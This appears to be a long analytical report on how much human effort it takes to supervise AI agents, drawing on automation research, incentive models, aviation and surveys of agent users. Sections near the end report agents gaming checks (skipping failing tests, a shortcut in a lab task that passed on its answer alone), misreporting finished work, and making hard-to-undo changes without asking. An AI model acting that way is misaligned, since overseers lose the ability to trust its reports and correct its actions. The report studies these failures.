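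The effect on human experts depends on how good the AI is. If it is only as capable as ordinary workers were before, more people become experts who handle exceptions. If it is as capable as the experts were, fewer people do that job, and those who remain have larger teams. Better agents don't necessarily make the best experts more expensive. In both numerical examples, a person who can solve every problem earns the same, because the team grows while the expert adds less to each agent's output. Catalini and colleagues, however, worry that the wages of top checkers may rise faster than their efficiency.

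Human time is the scarce resource in both models, but Ide and Talamàs do not predict a crisis. In their model, agents without a human supervisor work alone, and an agent that fails to solve a problem produces nothing. Catalini and colleagues assume that such an agent may produce something harmful that looks right.

The span formula also assumes that workers know when they are stuck. If an agent can fail without noticing, its supervisor has to check work that the agent considers finished. Let *v* be the time spent checking each output. The formula becomes:

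*n* = 1 ÷ (*v* + *h* × (1 − *z*))

The table below assumes that an agent spends an hour on each problem, and that the supervisor spends six minutes each time an agent needs help and three minutes on each check. The agents ask for help with the problems they cannot solve. In the last two columns, the supervisor does not rely on them to ask and also checks some or all of their outputs.

| Problems the agent solves | Span with no checks | Span when checking one output in ten | Span when checking every output |
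|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 18 | 10 |
| 80% | 50 | 40 | 14 |
| 90% | 100 | 67 | 17 |
| 95% | 200 | 100 | 18 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 167 | 20 |

Without checks, an improvement from 90% to 99% multiplies the span by ten. If the supervisor checks everything, the same improvement adds only three agents, and no further improvement can raise the span above 20. Much of the disagreement between the optimistic view and the bottleneck view is therefore about whether people can trust agents to recognize their own failures.

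Even without checks, the span may grow more slowly than the table implies. The problems that a better agent still can't solve are likely to be the hardest ones, so each request for help may take longer to answer.

### Making checks cheaper

Catalini and colleagues describe checking as biologically limited, because people have only so many hours and gain experience slowly. But good tools let a person check far more work in an hour, and in their own formula anything that shortens feedback time lowers the cost of checking. For example, a developer who can replay a day's trades in a minute no longer has to wait for customer complaints to learn of a mistake. Clearer displays of what an agent did and tamper-proof records of its data sources would also help. Software could do part of the checking, although an AI checker may miss the same mistakes as the agent.

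Some results are also much easier to check than to produce. Catalini and colleagues give the examples of protein structures and mathematical proofs, which people can verify without knowing how the AI found them.

The strongest objection is that Catalini and colleagues define verification as the checking that machines cannot yet do, which makes it hard to show that verification has become less scarce. Once a machine can do a check, as with a unit test (a small automatic test of one piece of code), they reclassify the check as execution. Their proof that agents' abilities outgrow people's capacity to check also treats wages, budgets and feedback times as fixed. It shows that more computing power does not automatically make checking cheaper, but it cannot rule out that better tools will.

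They could reply that a test covers only what somebody thought to test. Before writing a test for duplicate orders, a developer has to decide whether two identical orders a second apart are a mistake. New kinds of work keep raising such questions, and some have no clear answer. Still, the developer decides this once, and the test can then run on thousands of later changes. Human time therefore limits how quickly people can create good checks much more than how many outputs those checks can cover.

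### Outputs that are not worth checking

A check is worth doing only if it prevents more damage than it costs. If 5% of an agent's outputs contain a mistake and each mistake costs $100, a perfect check saves an average of $5 per output. If the agent improves and only 0.5% of outputs are wrong, the check saves 50 cents but takes just as long. People should then check less, unless they have also given the agent work where mistakes cost more.

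The four zones blur the difference between low-stakes and high-stakes work. Nobody would pay much to check how an agent has named some holiday photos, so the budget for checking that task is close to zero. The task can then fall in the runaway risk zone, alongside a program with a hidden security flaw, even though nothing is at stake. So a large amount of unchecked work doesn't necessarily mean there is danger.

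People can also learn about a large batch of outputs from a small sample. If an accountant checks 300 randomly chosen invoices and finds no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the whole batch are wrong. The accountant needs roughly the same number of checks for 10,000 invoices as for a million. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to rely on sampling, but they treat it as a form of rationing, in which each additional piece of unchecked work lowers the verified share. That treatment is too pessimistic for routine work with small, independent mistakes.

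Their reply is much stronger for rare disasters. If the agent sends a ruinous payment to the wrong account on one invoice in 10,000, a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of catching such an error. Sampling also works badly when outputs differ widely, and an old sample may be of little use after the firm changes the agent or gives it new work. A sensible firm would sample ordinary invoices and have a person check every very large payment.

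### Whether longer tasks cost more to check

Catalini and colleagues expect checking to become scarcer as agents take on longer work. But in their formula, the cost of checking depends on feedback time, which has no fixed relation to the length of the task. A computer may be able to check a proof in minutes even if it took months to find. It may take ten years to learn whether a one-page investment decision was right.

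Longer runs can need fewer checks. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models an agent that completes several steps in a row while a person checks only the last output. This saves the person time but makes it more likely that something in the run goes wrong.

If an agent gets each step of a ten-step job right 90% of the time, a person who checks every step and has the agent repeat any that fail needs about 11 checks on average. If the person checks only the finished job and has the agent redo all ten steps after a failure, each attempt has a 35% chance of being entirely right, and the person needs about 2.9 checks on average. Checking only at the end saves human time if a final check takes less than 3.9 times as long as checking a single step. If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, that limit rises to 9.1 times.

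More reliable agents therefore make long unchecked runs more attractive, even if the final check takes longer. The calculation assumes that the final output is enough to detect any mistake made during the run. Replaying old orders might be enough for the trading bug. But a market forecast could look reasonable even if the agent used the wrong data in its second step, and the supervisor would have to go back through the run to find out.

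## The view that better automation is harder to supervise

On the bottleneck view, checking takes a lot of expert time, but an expert who spends that time will usually find the mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave reasons to doubt this decades before AI agents existed. Her short paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983), about people who ran automated industrial plants, argues that automating most of a job can make the human part harder, so that the person left in charge needs more skill than before.

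### Bainbridge's argument

The argument starts with designers, who tend to see the human operator as unreliable and inefficient, so they automate everything they can and leave the operator the rest. Bainbridge called the rest "an arbitrary collection of tasks," because nobody chose those tasks to suit people. Designers may also have given little thought to helping the operator do them, and the operator has to cope with any mistakes in the design.

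One of the remaining tasks is watching for failures. Bainbridge argued from laboratory research that even highly motivated people lose attention within about half an hour when watching a display where almost nothing happens. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) points out that unskilled monitors would also not know what to look for, and would be useless if they had to take over.

The other remaining task is taking over when the automation fails. Skills fade without use, and operators who step in only twice a year get little practice. They also face harder problems, because the automation has already dealt with the easy ones. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which need people least often, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

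About 30 years later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* looked at case studies from three fields and found that the technology had become faster and more reliable, but the ironies remained.

The conclusion holds only where somebody must be able to take over. It does not matter much if accountants can no longer add long columns by hand, because they can replace a broken calculator. A firm whose invoicing agent fails may be able to wait a day or switch to another agent. But if a trading system is placing duplicate orders, somebody has to understand it immediately.

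### Attention and reliable machines

The half-hour limit comes from research on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer that moved around a dial in regular steps and to press a key whenever it jumped twice as far. They missed about one in six of the double jumps in the first half hour and about one in four over the next hour and a half, so their attention slipped quickly but they still caught most of the jumps.

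People who supervise agents seldom watch a single dial, so their more likely problem is complacency, which means checking a usually reliable system too little. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention. In a well-known 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system dealt with engine faults. The volunteers had to catch the faults the system missed. They caught about a third of them when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it alternated between high and low. When they had only the engines to watch, they caught nearly all of them.

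This is awkward for the view that supervision shrinks, because running more agents creates the competition for attention in which people stop noticing failures.

Experience only partly protects people from complacency about automation. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency among experts as well as novices, and practice alone did not remove it. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. *The Institutional Window* (2026) cites these figures as evidence that AI suggestions impair judgment. Very experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions more often, but their accuracy still fell from about 82% when the suggestion was right to about 46% when it was wrong.

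These experiments don't show whether people try less when the AI is better. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tested this with 181 professional recruiters, who reviewed nearly 8,000 résumés using AIs of different quality. Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* reports that recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly. Those with the weaker AI, which was right 75% of the time, stayed more alert, judged candidates more accurately, and improved as they went along.

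People can also trust an AI too little. Alex Moehring and colleagues studied hundreds of radiologists and found that those with an AI tool did about as well on average as those without it, although the AI alone outperformed about three-quarters of the radiologists. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* explains that the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgment. They also overlooked that they and the AI often relied on the same information.

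Even when people become complacent, a better agent can leave fewer mistakes. Suppose an agent gets 10% of its outputs wrong and its supervisor misses 20% of those mistakes, so 2% of outputs are wrong after checking. A new agent gets only 1% wrong, but the supervisor relaxes and misses 70% of its mistakes, which leaves 0.7% of outputs wrong. Even if the supervisor stopped checking altogether, the error rate would be 1%, half of what it was with the old agent.

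A small improvement is riskier because weaker checking can outweigh it. If an AI's error rate falls from 25% to 15%, but the person using it goes from catching half of its mistakes to catching none, the final error rate rises from 12.5% to 15%. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which workers divide limited effort among projects. If workers judge the AI accurately, a better AI always helps, because they can safely spend less effort on each project and complete more of them. If they overestimate the AI, they spend too little effort on each project, and improving the AI can lower total performance over some range of AI quality.

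Complacency therefore does the most harm when an agent has improved a little but its supervisor believes it has improved a lot. It also does more harm if people give better agents riskier work.

### How much practice keeps a skill alive

Evidence that AI erodes skills is newer. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues looked at colonoscopies that experienced doctors in four Polish centers performed without AI, before and after the centers began using AI to spot polyps. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28% of patients before the change and 22% after. The study was observational, so other changes at the centers could explain part of the drop.

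*The Institutional Window* presents a result by Singh and colleagues about how many cases people must keep working on themselves to maintain their skill. In the model, people learn from the cases where the AI fails, and lose skill when they leave cases to the AI. If π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how fast people learn from failures and γ is how fast their skill fades, then:

share of cases people must work on = γ ÷ (φπ + γ)

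If people learn ten times as fast from failures as they forget (φ = 10γ), they must work on 50% of cases to keep their skill when the AI fails 10% of the time. The share rises to 91% at a failure rate of 1%, and to 99% at 0.1%. In radiology, where the AI is good, *The Institutional Window* puts the share at more than nine cases in ten. Taken literally, this means radiologists would lose skill if their hospital handed more than a very small share of cases to a very good AI.

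This result depends heavily on the assumption that people learn only from failures. The share keeps rising as the AI improves unless people learn exactly as much from a correct output as from a failure, but the rise can be tiny. If they learn half as much from a correct output, the shares in the same example become 15%, 17% and 17%. A developer could then stay practiced enough to supervise agents by working without them about one day in six, which is significant but manageable.

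### Paying people to look for rare mistakes

Supervision can also fail when people can pay attention but have little reason to. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox. When an AI is almost always right, careful checking rarely changes the result, so a reviewer who is paid for good results gains little by checking. Cachon told the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative that the price of getting reviewers to check "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better."

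A small example shows why. A worker reviews an agent's outputs. Each check catches any mistake but takes effort that the worker values at $2. A mistake that gets through costs the firm $10,000. The firm can see whether the final output is right, but not whether the worker checked it. It also can't fine the worker, so it pays a bonus for each correct output.

If the agent's error rate is *p*, a worker who never checks still earns the bonus with probability 1 − *p*. Checking raises that to certainty, so it adds *p* × bonus to the worker's average pay. The worker will check only if this is at least $2:

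bonus ≥ $2 ÷ *p*

| Agent's error rate | Average damage one check prevents | Bonus needed per output |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,000 | $20 |
| 1% | $100 | $200 |
| 0.1% | $10 | $2,000 |

In every row, $2 of effort would prevent more than $2 of damage. But the firm will pay for checking only in the first row, because in the other two the bonus costs more than the mistakes. The bonus has to be so large because a worker who does nothing would also collect it almost every time.

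The firm's total cost per output is $20 with the worst agent, which a person checks; $100 with the middle one, which nobody checks; and $10 with the best, which nobody checks either. If repairs cost little, the firm would rather have the worst agent than the middle one. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online publication, lists choosing a less reliable AI among the ways firms may respond, along with delaying adoption and accepting occasional failures. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, had already shown that an employer may invest less in an AI's reliability to keep people motivated. In the example, though, an agent with an error rate below 0.2% is better than the worst agent even without checks.

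Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that the problem extends beyond simple bonuses. Under any payment rule based only on the accuracy of the results, the pay needed to sustain effort grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero. But it may grow much more slowly under some rules. Suppose the firm pays a single bonus only if all 1,000 outputs in a batch are correct. At an error rate of 0.1%, a worker who never checks has a 37% chance of getting it. A bonus of about $3,160 makes checking worthwhile, or roughly $3 per output instead of $2,000. If the error rate falls to 0.01%, the bonus needed rises to $21 per output.

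Many employees already have something like a batch bonus, because they can lose their jobs over a serious mistake. The paradox is therefore most worrying when reviewers are paid by the piece or when nobody will trace their mistakes back to them. It is less worrying for a developer who will be woken at night if the trading system fails.

Yin and colleagues propose planting mistakes for reviewers to find. If the firm plants a mistake in 2% of outputs and pays $100 for each one a reviewer catches, checking earns an average of $2 per output however good the agent is. This works only if reviewers can't tell planted mistakes from real ones. With working software, the firm would also have to remove every planted mistake that a reviewer missed.

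Knowing where an agent is likely to fail helps even more. If all the wrong outputs, 1% of the total, come from a recognizable tenth of the work, the error rate in that tenth is 10%. The firm can then pay $20 per output for that tenth and nothing for the rest, which averages $2 per output instead of $200. Cachon calls it "an incredibly powerful skill" to judge when to let the AI work alone and when to step in.

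AI can weaken workers' incentive to do excellent work even if its error rate stays the same. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) assumes that AI makes acceptable work much easier but excellent work only a little easier. Suppose excellent work used to cost a worker $10 of effort and always succeeded, while acceptable work cost $6 and succeeded 80% of the time. A firm that paid only for success had to offer $20 to make the extra $4 of effort worthwhile. If AI lowers the two costs to $9 and $3, the extra effort rises to $6 and the firm has to offer $30. It may decide to pay less and settle for acceptable work.

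All these models assume that people respond mainly to money. Many professionals check their work because they care about it or about their reputation, and that motivation doesn't have to weaken as errors become rarer. But Knowledge at Wharton warns that professional norms alone will not sustain attention when an AI rarely fails.

### What happens when people supervise agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and summarize it as "oversight degrades the overseer." An agent's user has to pursue a goal, approve the agent's actions, judge its output and foresee side effects, all at once. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people take shortcuts in response and gradually lose the skills they would need to supervise better.

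The work is a position paper with no new data, and it uses very different kinds of evidence for its claims. The best evidence from agents concerns shortcuts in supervision. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. For the loss of skills, Mitchell and colleagues rely on studies of older automation and other AI tools, such as an experiment in which people wrote essays with a chatbot. None of these studies tested people's unaided ability after a year of supervising agents.

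There is also little evidence for approval fatigue, the tendency to stop paying close attention after approving many requests from an agent. Mitchell and colleagues cite other work to show that it happens, but give no figures. The conditions for it are present, since people who are busy with other things receive many requests, most of them harmless. But a high approval rate would be weak evidence of fatigue, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of these requests. Mitchell and colleagues suggest better signs, such as reviews getting shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or reviewers missing planted errors. Software can also address the cause more directly by reducing the number of requests.

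Mitchell and colleagues also describe a potential feedback loop, which they do not claim to have observed. Developers often train AI systems on people's reactions to their output. If tired supervisors approve whatever sounds confident, agents may learn to sound confident and to present plans that are easy to skim.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) gives firsthand evidence from a computational biology laboratory, where scientists were testing how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex did ordinary lab work. One task used videos of fruit flies under a light that turned on and off. The agent had to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average the results across the group. Instead, it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted range.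 The agent would have passed if the scientists had checked only its answer.

Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described how an agent can shift every label by one video frame because Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one. The program still runs without errors and the graph looks plausible, so Ryo looks at a plot of the left and right legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. This quick check can reveal an earlier mistake in the analysis, though it could miss a shift of one frame.

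Both cases support Bainbridge's point that a monitor needs expertise. Someone who did not know how biologists average measurements across animals would have had no reason to object to the single fly. The cases also show that writing instructions can require the work that the agent was meant to save. The scientists debated whether to give agents only a goal or also the method. Agents did a little worse with short instructions, but the scientists had to do much of the thinking themselves to write long ones.

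Passi and Singh also describe a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. The agents were asked which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east, and they exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take 29 minutes, probably longer than looking up the answer.

Passi and Singh state the central claim of this view, that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because people become complacent, but their fieldwork did not compare the two. The scientists they observed were looking for failures and examined the agents' work after it was finished, so they had good reason to stay alert. Passi also co-wrote the paper by Mitchell and colleagues and the interview study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, so the three works are not fully independent. The best direct evidence that people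 supervise a better AI less well is still the experiment with recruiters, whose AI made recommendations but did not act on its own.

### Airliners without flight engineers

Aviation is the main counterexample. Large airliners once carried two pilots and a flight engineer, who managed the engines, fuel and electrical systems. In 1981 a US presidential task force concluded that two pilots could safely fly a new generation of more automated jets, and the flight engineer's job gradually disappeared. Flying became much safer over the same decades. Barnett and Reig Torra of MIT estimated that the risk of death on a commercial flight fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

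Better engines, navigation and collision warnings contributed to this, so it would be wrong to attribute it to the smaller crew. But if the ironies of automation always outweighed its benefits, the record would be much worse.

The industry spent heavily on the problem. Under US rules, a manufacturer has to show that the crew can handle the workload before an aircraft enters service. Pilots qualify separately for each type of large jet, and airline captains traditionally return every six months for a simulator session or a flight test, where they practice engine failures and other emergencies they may never meet in service. One pilot flies while the other monitors, and during takeoff and landing the crew may not do anything unrelated to the flight. Independent investigators study accidents, and pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence.

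Even so, pilots have lost some skills. In 2014 Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, but many had trouble with mental work, such as keeping track of their position without the map display. In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot switched off. The crew lost control of an aircraft they could have kept flying, and all 228 people on board died. Regulators later urged airlines to give pilots more practice flying by hand and required training in recovering from a stall.

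Few of these safeguards exist for AI agents. Nobody needs a license or a twice-yearly test to supervise a coding agent. The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, but it doesn't treat ordinary coding or invoicing as high-risk. Much of what Mitchell and colleagues recommend would be familiar to a pilot, including regular practice without AI, enforced breaks and a separate reviewer who doesn't benefit from approving the work. Passi and Singh want organizations to secure access to incident records before adopting an agent, and to decide in advance who can stop it. Both groups propose these measures because they think current practice falls short.

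Some of aviation's methods would also be hard to copy. A pilot may fly the same type of aircraft for ten years and learn how it fails. AI companies release new models every few months, so a developer's sense of an agent's weaknesses can quickly go out of date. An aircraft does one kind of job, so instructors can list most of the likely emergencies. A single agent may fix a bug in the morning and draft a contract in the afternoon. But a developer can usually undo an agent's mistake, and has hours rather than seconds to work out what happened.

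Automation in aviation also saved less human labor than the counterexample might suggest. It cut the cockpit crew from three people to two, and after more than 40 years of further improvement, each airliner still has two highly trained pilots.

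## What people who run agents report doing, and for how long

Software logs miss most of the time people spend supervising agents, so several groups of researchers have asked people about it directly. The answers can cover reading and reworking that no log records, but they also depend on who responds, what counts as AI in the questions, and how well people remember their week.

### The Work AI Index

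Office workers spend 6.4 hours a week making AI usable, according to one widely reported estimate. It comes from Glean's Work AI Index, which the company's research institute developed with academics and based on a survey of 6,000 people who work mainly on computers. According to Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026), 3,000 of them were in the United States and 1,500 each in the United Kingdom and Australia, and they answered between December 2025 and January 2026. Hinds and Leonardi (2026), in *How Much Time Do Your Employees Spend Botsitting?*, urge managers to account for this hidden work.

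Glean's respondents spent an average of 2.3 hours a week giving AI context it lacked, 2.2 hours supervising its output and 1.7 hours debugging its mistakes. Glean calls this work "botsitting". It took up 37% of their time with AI, which implies about 17 hours a week in total. They spent another 36% of that time producing work with AI, and 27% learning tools and building agents. Some of that 27% may be upkeep, which is also supervision labor.

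However, the survey covers AI in general, not only agents. Someone who asks a chatbot for a summary, spots a mistake and asks again counts as botsitting. A chatbot needs a person at every step, but each answer may be short and easy to check, whereas an agent can work alone for an hour and then produce work that takes all afternoon to review. People who run agents could therefore spend much more or much less time than the survey's average of 6.4 hours.

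Neither Glean's article about the index nor its press release gives the wording of the questions. This matters because "supervising output" is vague. Some people would count all the time they spend reading a report they asked for, while others would count only the time spent looking for mistakes in it.

Glean also has an interest in the results. The largest part of botsitting is supplying context, and Glean sells software that connects AI to a company's documents and data. Respondents whose AI tools lacked context were more likely to feel worn out by AI (50%, compared with 18% of the others) and to clean up after it at least weekly (35%, compared with 24%). Glean recommends giving AI better access to company information. Large time savings also suit a company that sells AI, so Glean benefits from both of its main figures. This is a good reason not to rely on the exact numbers, but it doesn't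 make them wrong, and other studies also find that briefing an AI takes work.

### Why six hours of botsitting is not six hours lost

ITPro's article on the British respondents is titled *'Botsitting' is destroying productivity*, but 77% of them said AI made them more productive, and they estimated that it saved them about 12 hours a week. Time spent supervising AI is a loss only if people would have done the same work faster without it.

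Suppose an analyst used to spend five hours on a sales memo: one finding the figures, three writing and one checking. With AI, the analyst spends an hour finding and uploading the figures, an hour checking the draft and half an hour correcting it. The full two and a half hours count as botsitting, though the memo now takes half as long. Two of those hours aren't new work, because the analyst already had to find the figures and check the memo.

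Across all three countries, respondents said AI saved them about 11 hours a week. Glean describes more than half of this time as coming back in the form of botsitting, which is true only if people had not already allowed for botsitting when they estimated their savings. The net saving depends on what they meant:

| What respondents meant by 11 hours saved | Time still to subtract | Net saving per week |
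|---|---|---|
| Time left over after all their work with AI | None | 11 hours |
| Time saved before botsitting | 6.4 hours | 4.6 hours |
| Hours of work that AI did for them | All 17.3 hours with AI | −6.3 hours |

The last row is too pessimistic, because the 17.3 hours include work people did themselves with AI's help. But respondents also said AI automated 27% of their output, and 27% of a 40-hour week is 10.8 hours, which is close to the 11 hours. The match may be a coincidence, but if it isn't, the 11 hours measure how much work AI did rather than how much time people got back.

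75% of respondents said AI made them more productive, but only 13% said it had significantly improved their organization's performance. Hidden supervision could explain the difference. Employees may also use the time they save for things that don't affect company results, or they may not be in a position to judge those results.

Less botsitting is not always better. When people skip checks, AI appears to need less supervision than it does. Glean found that 41% sometimes delivered AI-generated work they could not explain, and 12% knowingly passed on output they believed was wrong. Where employers measured only productivity, 74% admitted to at least one such shortcut, compared with 64% where employers also measured quality.

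Glean suggests that more capable AI may make people less careful, since the tools whose users report some of the largest productivity gains also have more users who admit to taking shortcuts. Among Claude users, 92% admitted to them, compared with 34% of Microsoft Copilot users. This is only weak evidence that better automation is harder to supervise. ChatGPT users reported larger gains than Claude users but fewer shortcuts. Heavy users of any AI also take more shortcuts than light users, and the tools may attract different kinds of users.

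### Developers with lighter workloads and demanding supervision

Surveys of software developers come closer to measuring the supervision of agents. Wu and colleagues recruited current users of coding agents in August and September 2026, offering a $6 reward. They kept 203 of 583 submissions. They dropped 251 because they were finished suspiciously fast, and five because the respondents identified themselves as bots or language models. One answer they rejected by hand began, "A strong survey response would be:". Surveys about AI need careful screening because people can use AI to fill them in.

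Agents reduced the workload of 83% of the remaining developers and the mental effort of 72%, and 76% thought agents were worth the money. But 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. The most demanding were reviewing code they hadn't written (59%), tracking changes across several files, sessions or agents (58%), and being unsure whether the output was correct and complete (57%).

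Half of the developers said both that agents lightened their workload and that supervising them was demanding. About 52% would have given both answers if the two were unrelated, so developers who found supervision demanding were about as likely as the rest to report a lighter workload. This makes sense if agents remove hours of typing but leave the work that needs the most concentration. The survey had no question about hours, so we can't tell whether the lighter workload came with a shorter day.

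How closely people supervise an agent depends a lot on the person. Developers rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in their ratings, while differences between activities explained 2%. Average supervision hours, even for a single kind of work, would therefore combine very different habits.

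The survey also found that 64% of developers often approved at least one kind of agent action, such as accessing the internet or running a destructive command, without looking closely. Among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code, the figure was 61%. Asking for approval therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone considers the request. This is some evidence of approval fatigue, but the survey can't show whether these developers used to be more careful.

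### Ten hours saved at JetBrains

*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) mainly examines what an engineer's spending on AI measures at JetBrains, which makes software for programmers. In weeks when engineers used twice their usual number of tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for), they saved only about 10% more changes to the code. Token counts also leave out the engineers' own time, which the researchers consider the larger cost.

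An anonymous company survey asked 412 employees how many hours a tool had saved them that week, and they could give a negative number if it had lost them time. This is better than asking about savings and supervision separately, because respondents subtract one from the other themselves. Technical employees reported that the agent had saved time in 91% of their evaluations of two coding agents. The median saving was 10 hours, and the middle half of answers ran from 5 to 20.

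Engineers who used an agent only for coding reported saving a median of 3 hours, while those who also used it for at least two other kinds of work, such as research or planning, reported saving 10. These savings don't necessarily mean shorter weeks, because some engineers described work they would never have attempted without the agent. Of 44 such descriptions, only one was of work that would have happened anyway, just more slowly. An engineer who spends five hours with an agent on a prototype that would have taken 25 hours by hand may report saving 20. But if they would not otherwise have built it, they have gained a prototype and have five fewer hours for everything else.

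Engineers also reported larger savings when a task would otherwise have involved more colleagues. Some may have counted their colleagues' time as well as their own.

When asked how they had lost time, 49% of those who gave a substantive answer mentioned wrong or poor output, 24% practical problems such as outages and usage limits, 21% prompting and steering the agent, and 18% checking its work. People who complained of worthless output reported the same median savings as everyone else who answered, so they seem to have treated it as a normal part of using agents.

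The hours don't include mental strain or the time colleagues spend handling AI-generated material. Mental strain was almost unrelated to the time saved. Agents increased the mental load of 31% of technical users and reduced it for 51%. One user said, "I do more, but my brain gets much more tired." Of the employees who answered, 55% had handled material from coworkers that they suspected was AI-generated. This took an average of 1.6 hours a week, which is small compared with the reported savings. Team leads handled such material more often than others but reported no greater benefit from AI.

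JetBrains makes AI coding tools, so its staff may be unusually good at using agents or keen on them. The company tried to limit this bias by inviting skeptics to respond, and 3% of respondents used none of the AI tools it paid for. Still, only 16% of employees took part.

### An earlier study of the shift toward checking

*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed professional engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025, and 95 people answered both times. Each engineer said whether AI had made them spend more or less time designing, writing, refactoring (reorganizing existing code), reviewing, testing and debugging. Most reported spending less time on most of these tasks, and 82% reported spending less time writing code. The balance of their work shifted modestly toward checking.

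This is less checking than a strong version of the bottleneck view would predict. Vella and Blincoe suggest that some of the saved time went into "supervisory engineering work", which includes directing the AI and shaping, evaluating and correcting its output. The list of six tasks had no entry for directing AI, so the engineers could not report that time. But they may also have just finished tasks faster and started new ones. The answers don't show how much time went to each activity.

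The engineers consistently felt more productive, but their concentration and mental load got worse. The same combination appears among agent users in 2026, so it isn't unique to long autonomous runs.

The findings on checking may not carry over as well to today's agents, because the engineers were mostly supervising assistants that produced much less work at a time. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents wrote. Both studies also surveyed only people who were using AI at the time, so they would have excluded any engineer who had given up on it because checking took too long. This makes supervision look more manageable than it is across everyone who tries AI.

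### The failures that call people back

These hours don't explain why people have to return to their agents. To find out, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026 for *Babysitting AI Agents*. They looked for cases where an agent carried out a task in a way its user did not want, and excluded cases where the agent lacked the ability, such as to solve a coding problem.

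An AI classifier found such failures in 4,367 posts. Many posts described more than one, and the 6,623 reports fell into seven groups:

| Kind of failure | Share of reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | Running for hours without making progress |
| Not following instructions or plans | 26.8% | Departing from a plan the user approved |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reporting that it updated a file when it had not |
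| Misjudging its authority | 15.7% | Making a change that is hard to undo without asking |
| Poor social behavior | 6.8% | Sounding more certain than it should |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | Revealing customers' names |
| Gaming the goal | 1.9% | Skipping failing tests instead of fixing the code |

These failures call for different kinds of supervision. One stuck agent apologized 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. Somebody needed to notice, and a supervisor who planned to return at the end of the run would have found nothing finished. Misrepresentation makes the easiest check, reading the agent's own account of its work, less reliable. An agent that departs from an approved plan can waste the time its user spent on the plan and still require a full review.

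Reddit users complained about agents going ahead without asking in 4.2% of reports, and about agents asking unnecessarily in 1.2%. This suggests that many users would accept more interruptions in return for fewer surprises. But people may rarely post about unnecessary questions, since those make dull stories.

The survey by Wu and colleagues, which used a different method, found similar problems. Of the developers surveyed, 54% had stepped in because an agent chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% because it changed more than they had asked for. And 41% often had agents claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken.

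Mittal and colleagues also found that failures to follow instructions and plans fell from 31% of reports to 21% over the 18 months, while the share involving problems with stopping and resources grew. They suggest that agents got better at following instructions, and that people responded by giving them larger tasks. But the shares must add up to 100%, so when one falls, others rise even if those failures have not become more common. The posts also can't show how often agents fail, because people choose what to post and the classifier missed about a third of the failures that human readers identified.

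### What people forget

Mittal and colleagues questioned 73 experienced users of AI agents to find out how common each failure was. They first asked each person to recall a time when an agent had not met their expectations. Only 36 described a specific failure of the kind they were studying, and these answers covered 14 of the 23 types the researchers had identified on Reddit.

The participants then read short descriptions of failures and said whether they had experienced them. This time, every type was familiar to at least one person. Thirteen of the 16 people who read about excessive flattery or apology had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. Across all 23 types, how often people recalled a failure unprompted was unrelated to how often they recognized it from a description.

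This is a problem whenever survey respondents add up their supervision from memory. They can easily forget small, frequent corrections, while one bad afternoon may dominate their impression of the week. The JetBrains survey covered only the past week, which should help. But people cannot report problems they never found, and the participants expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice.

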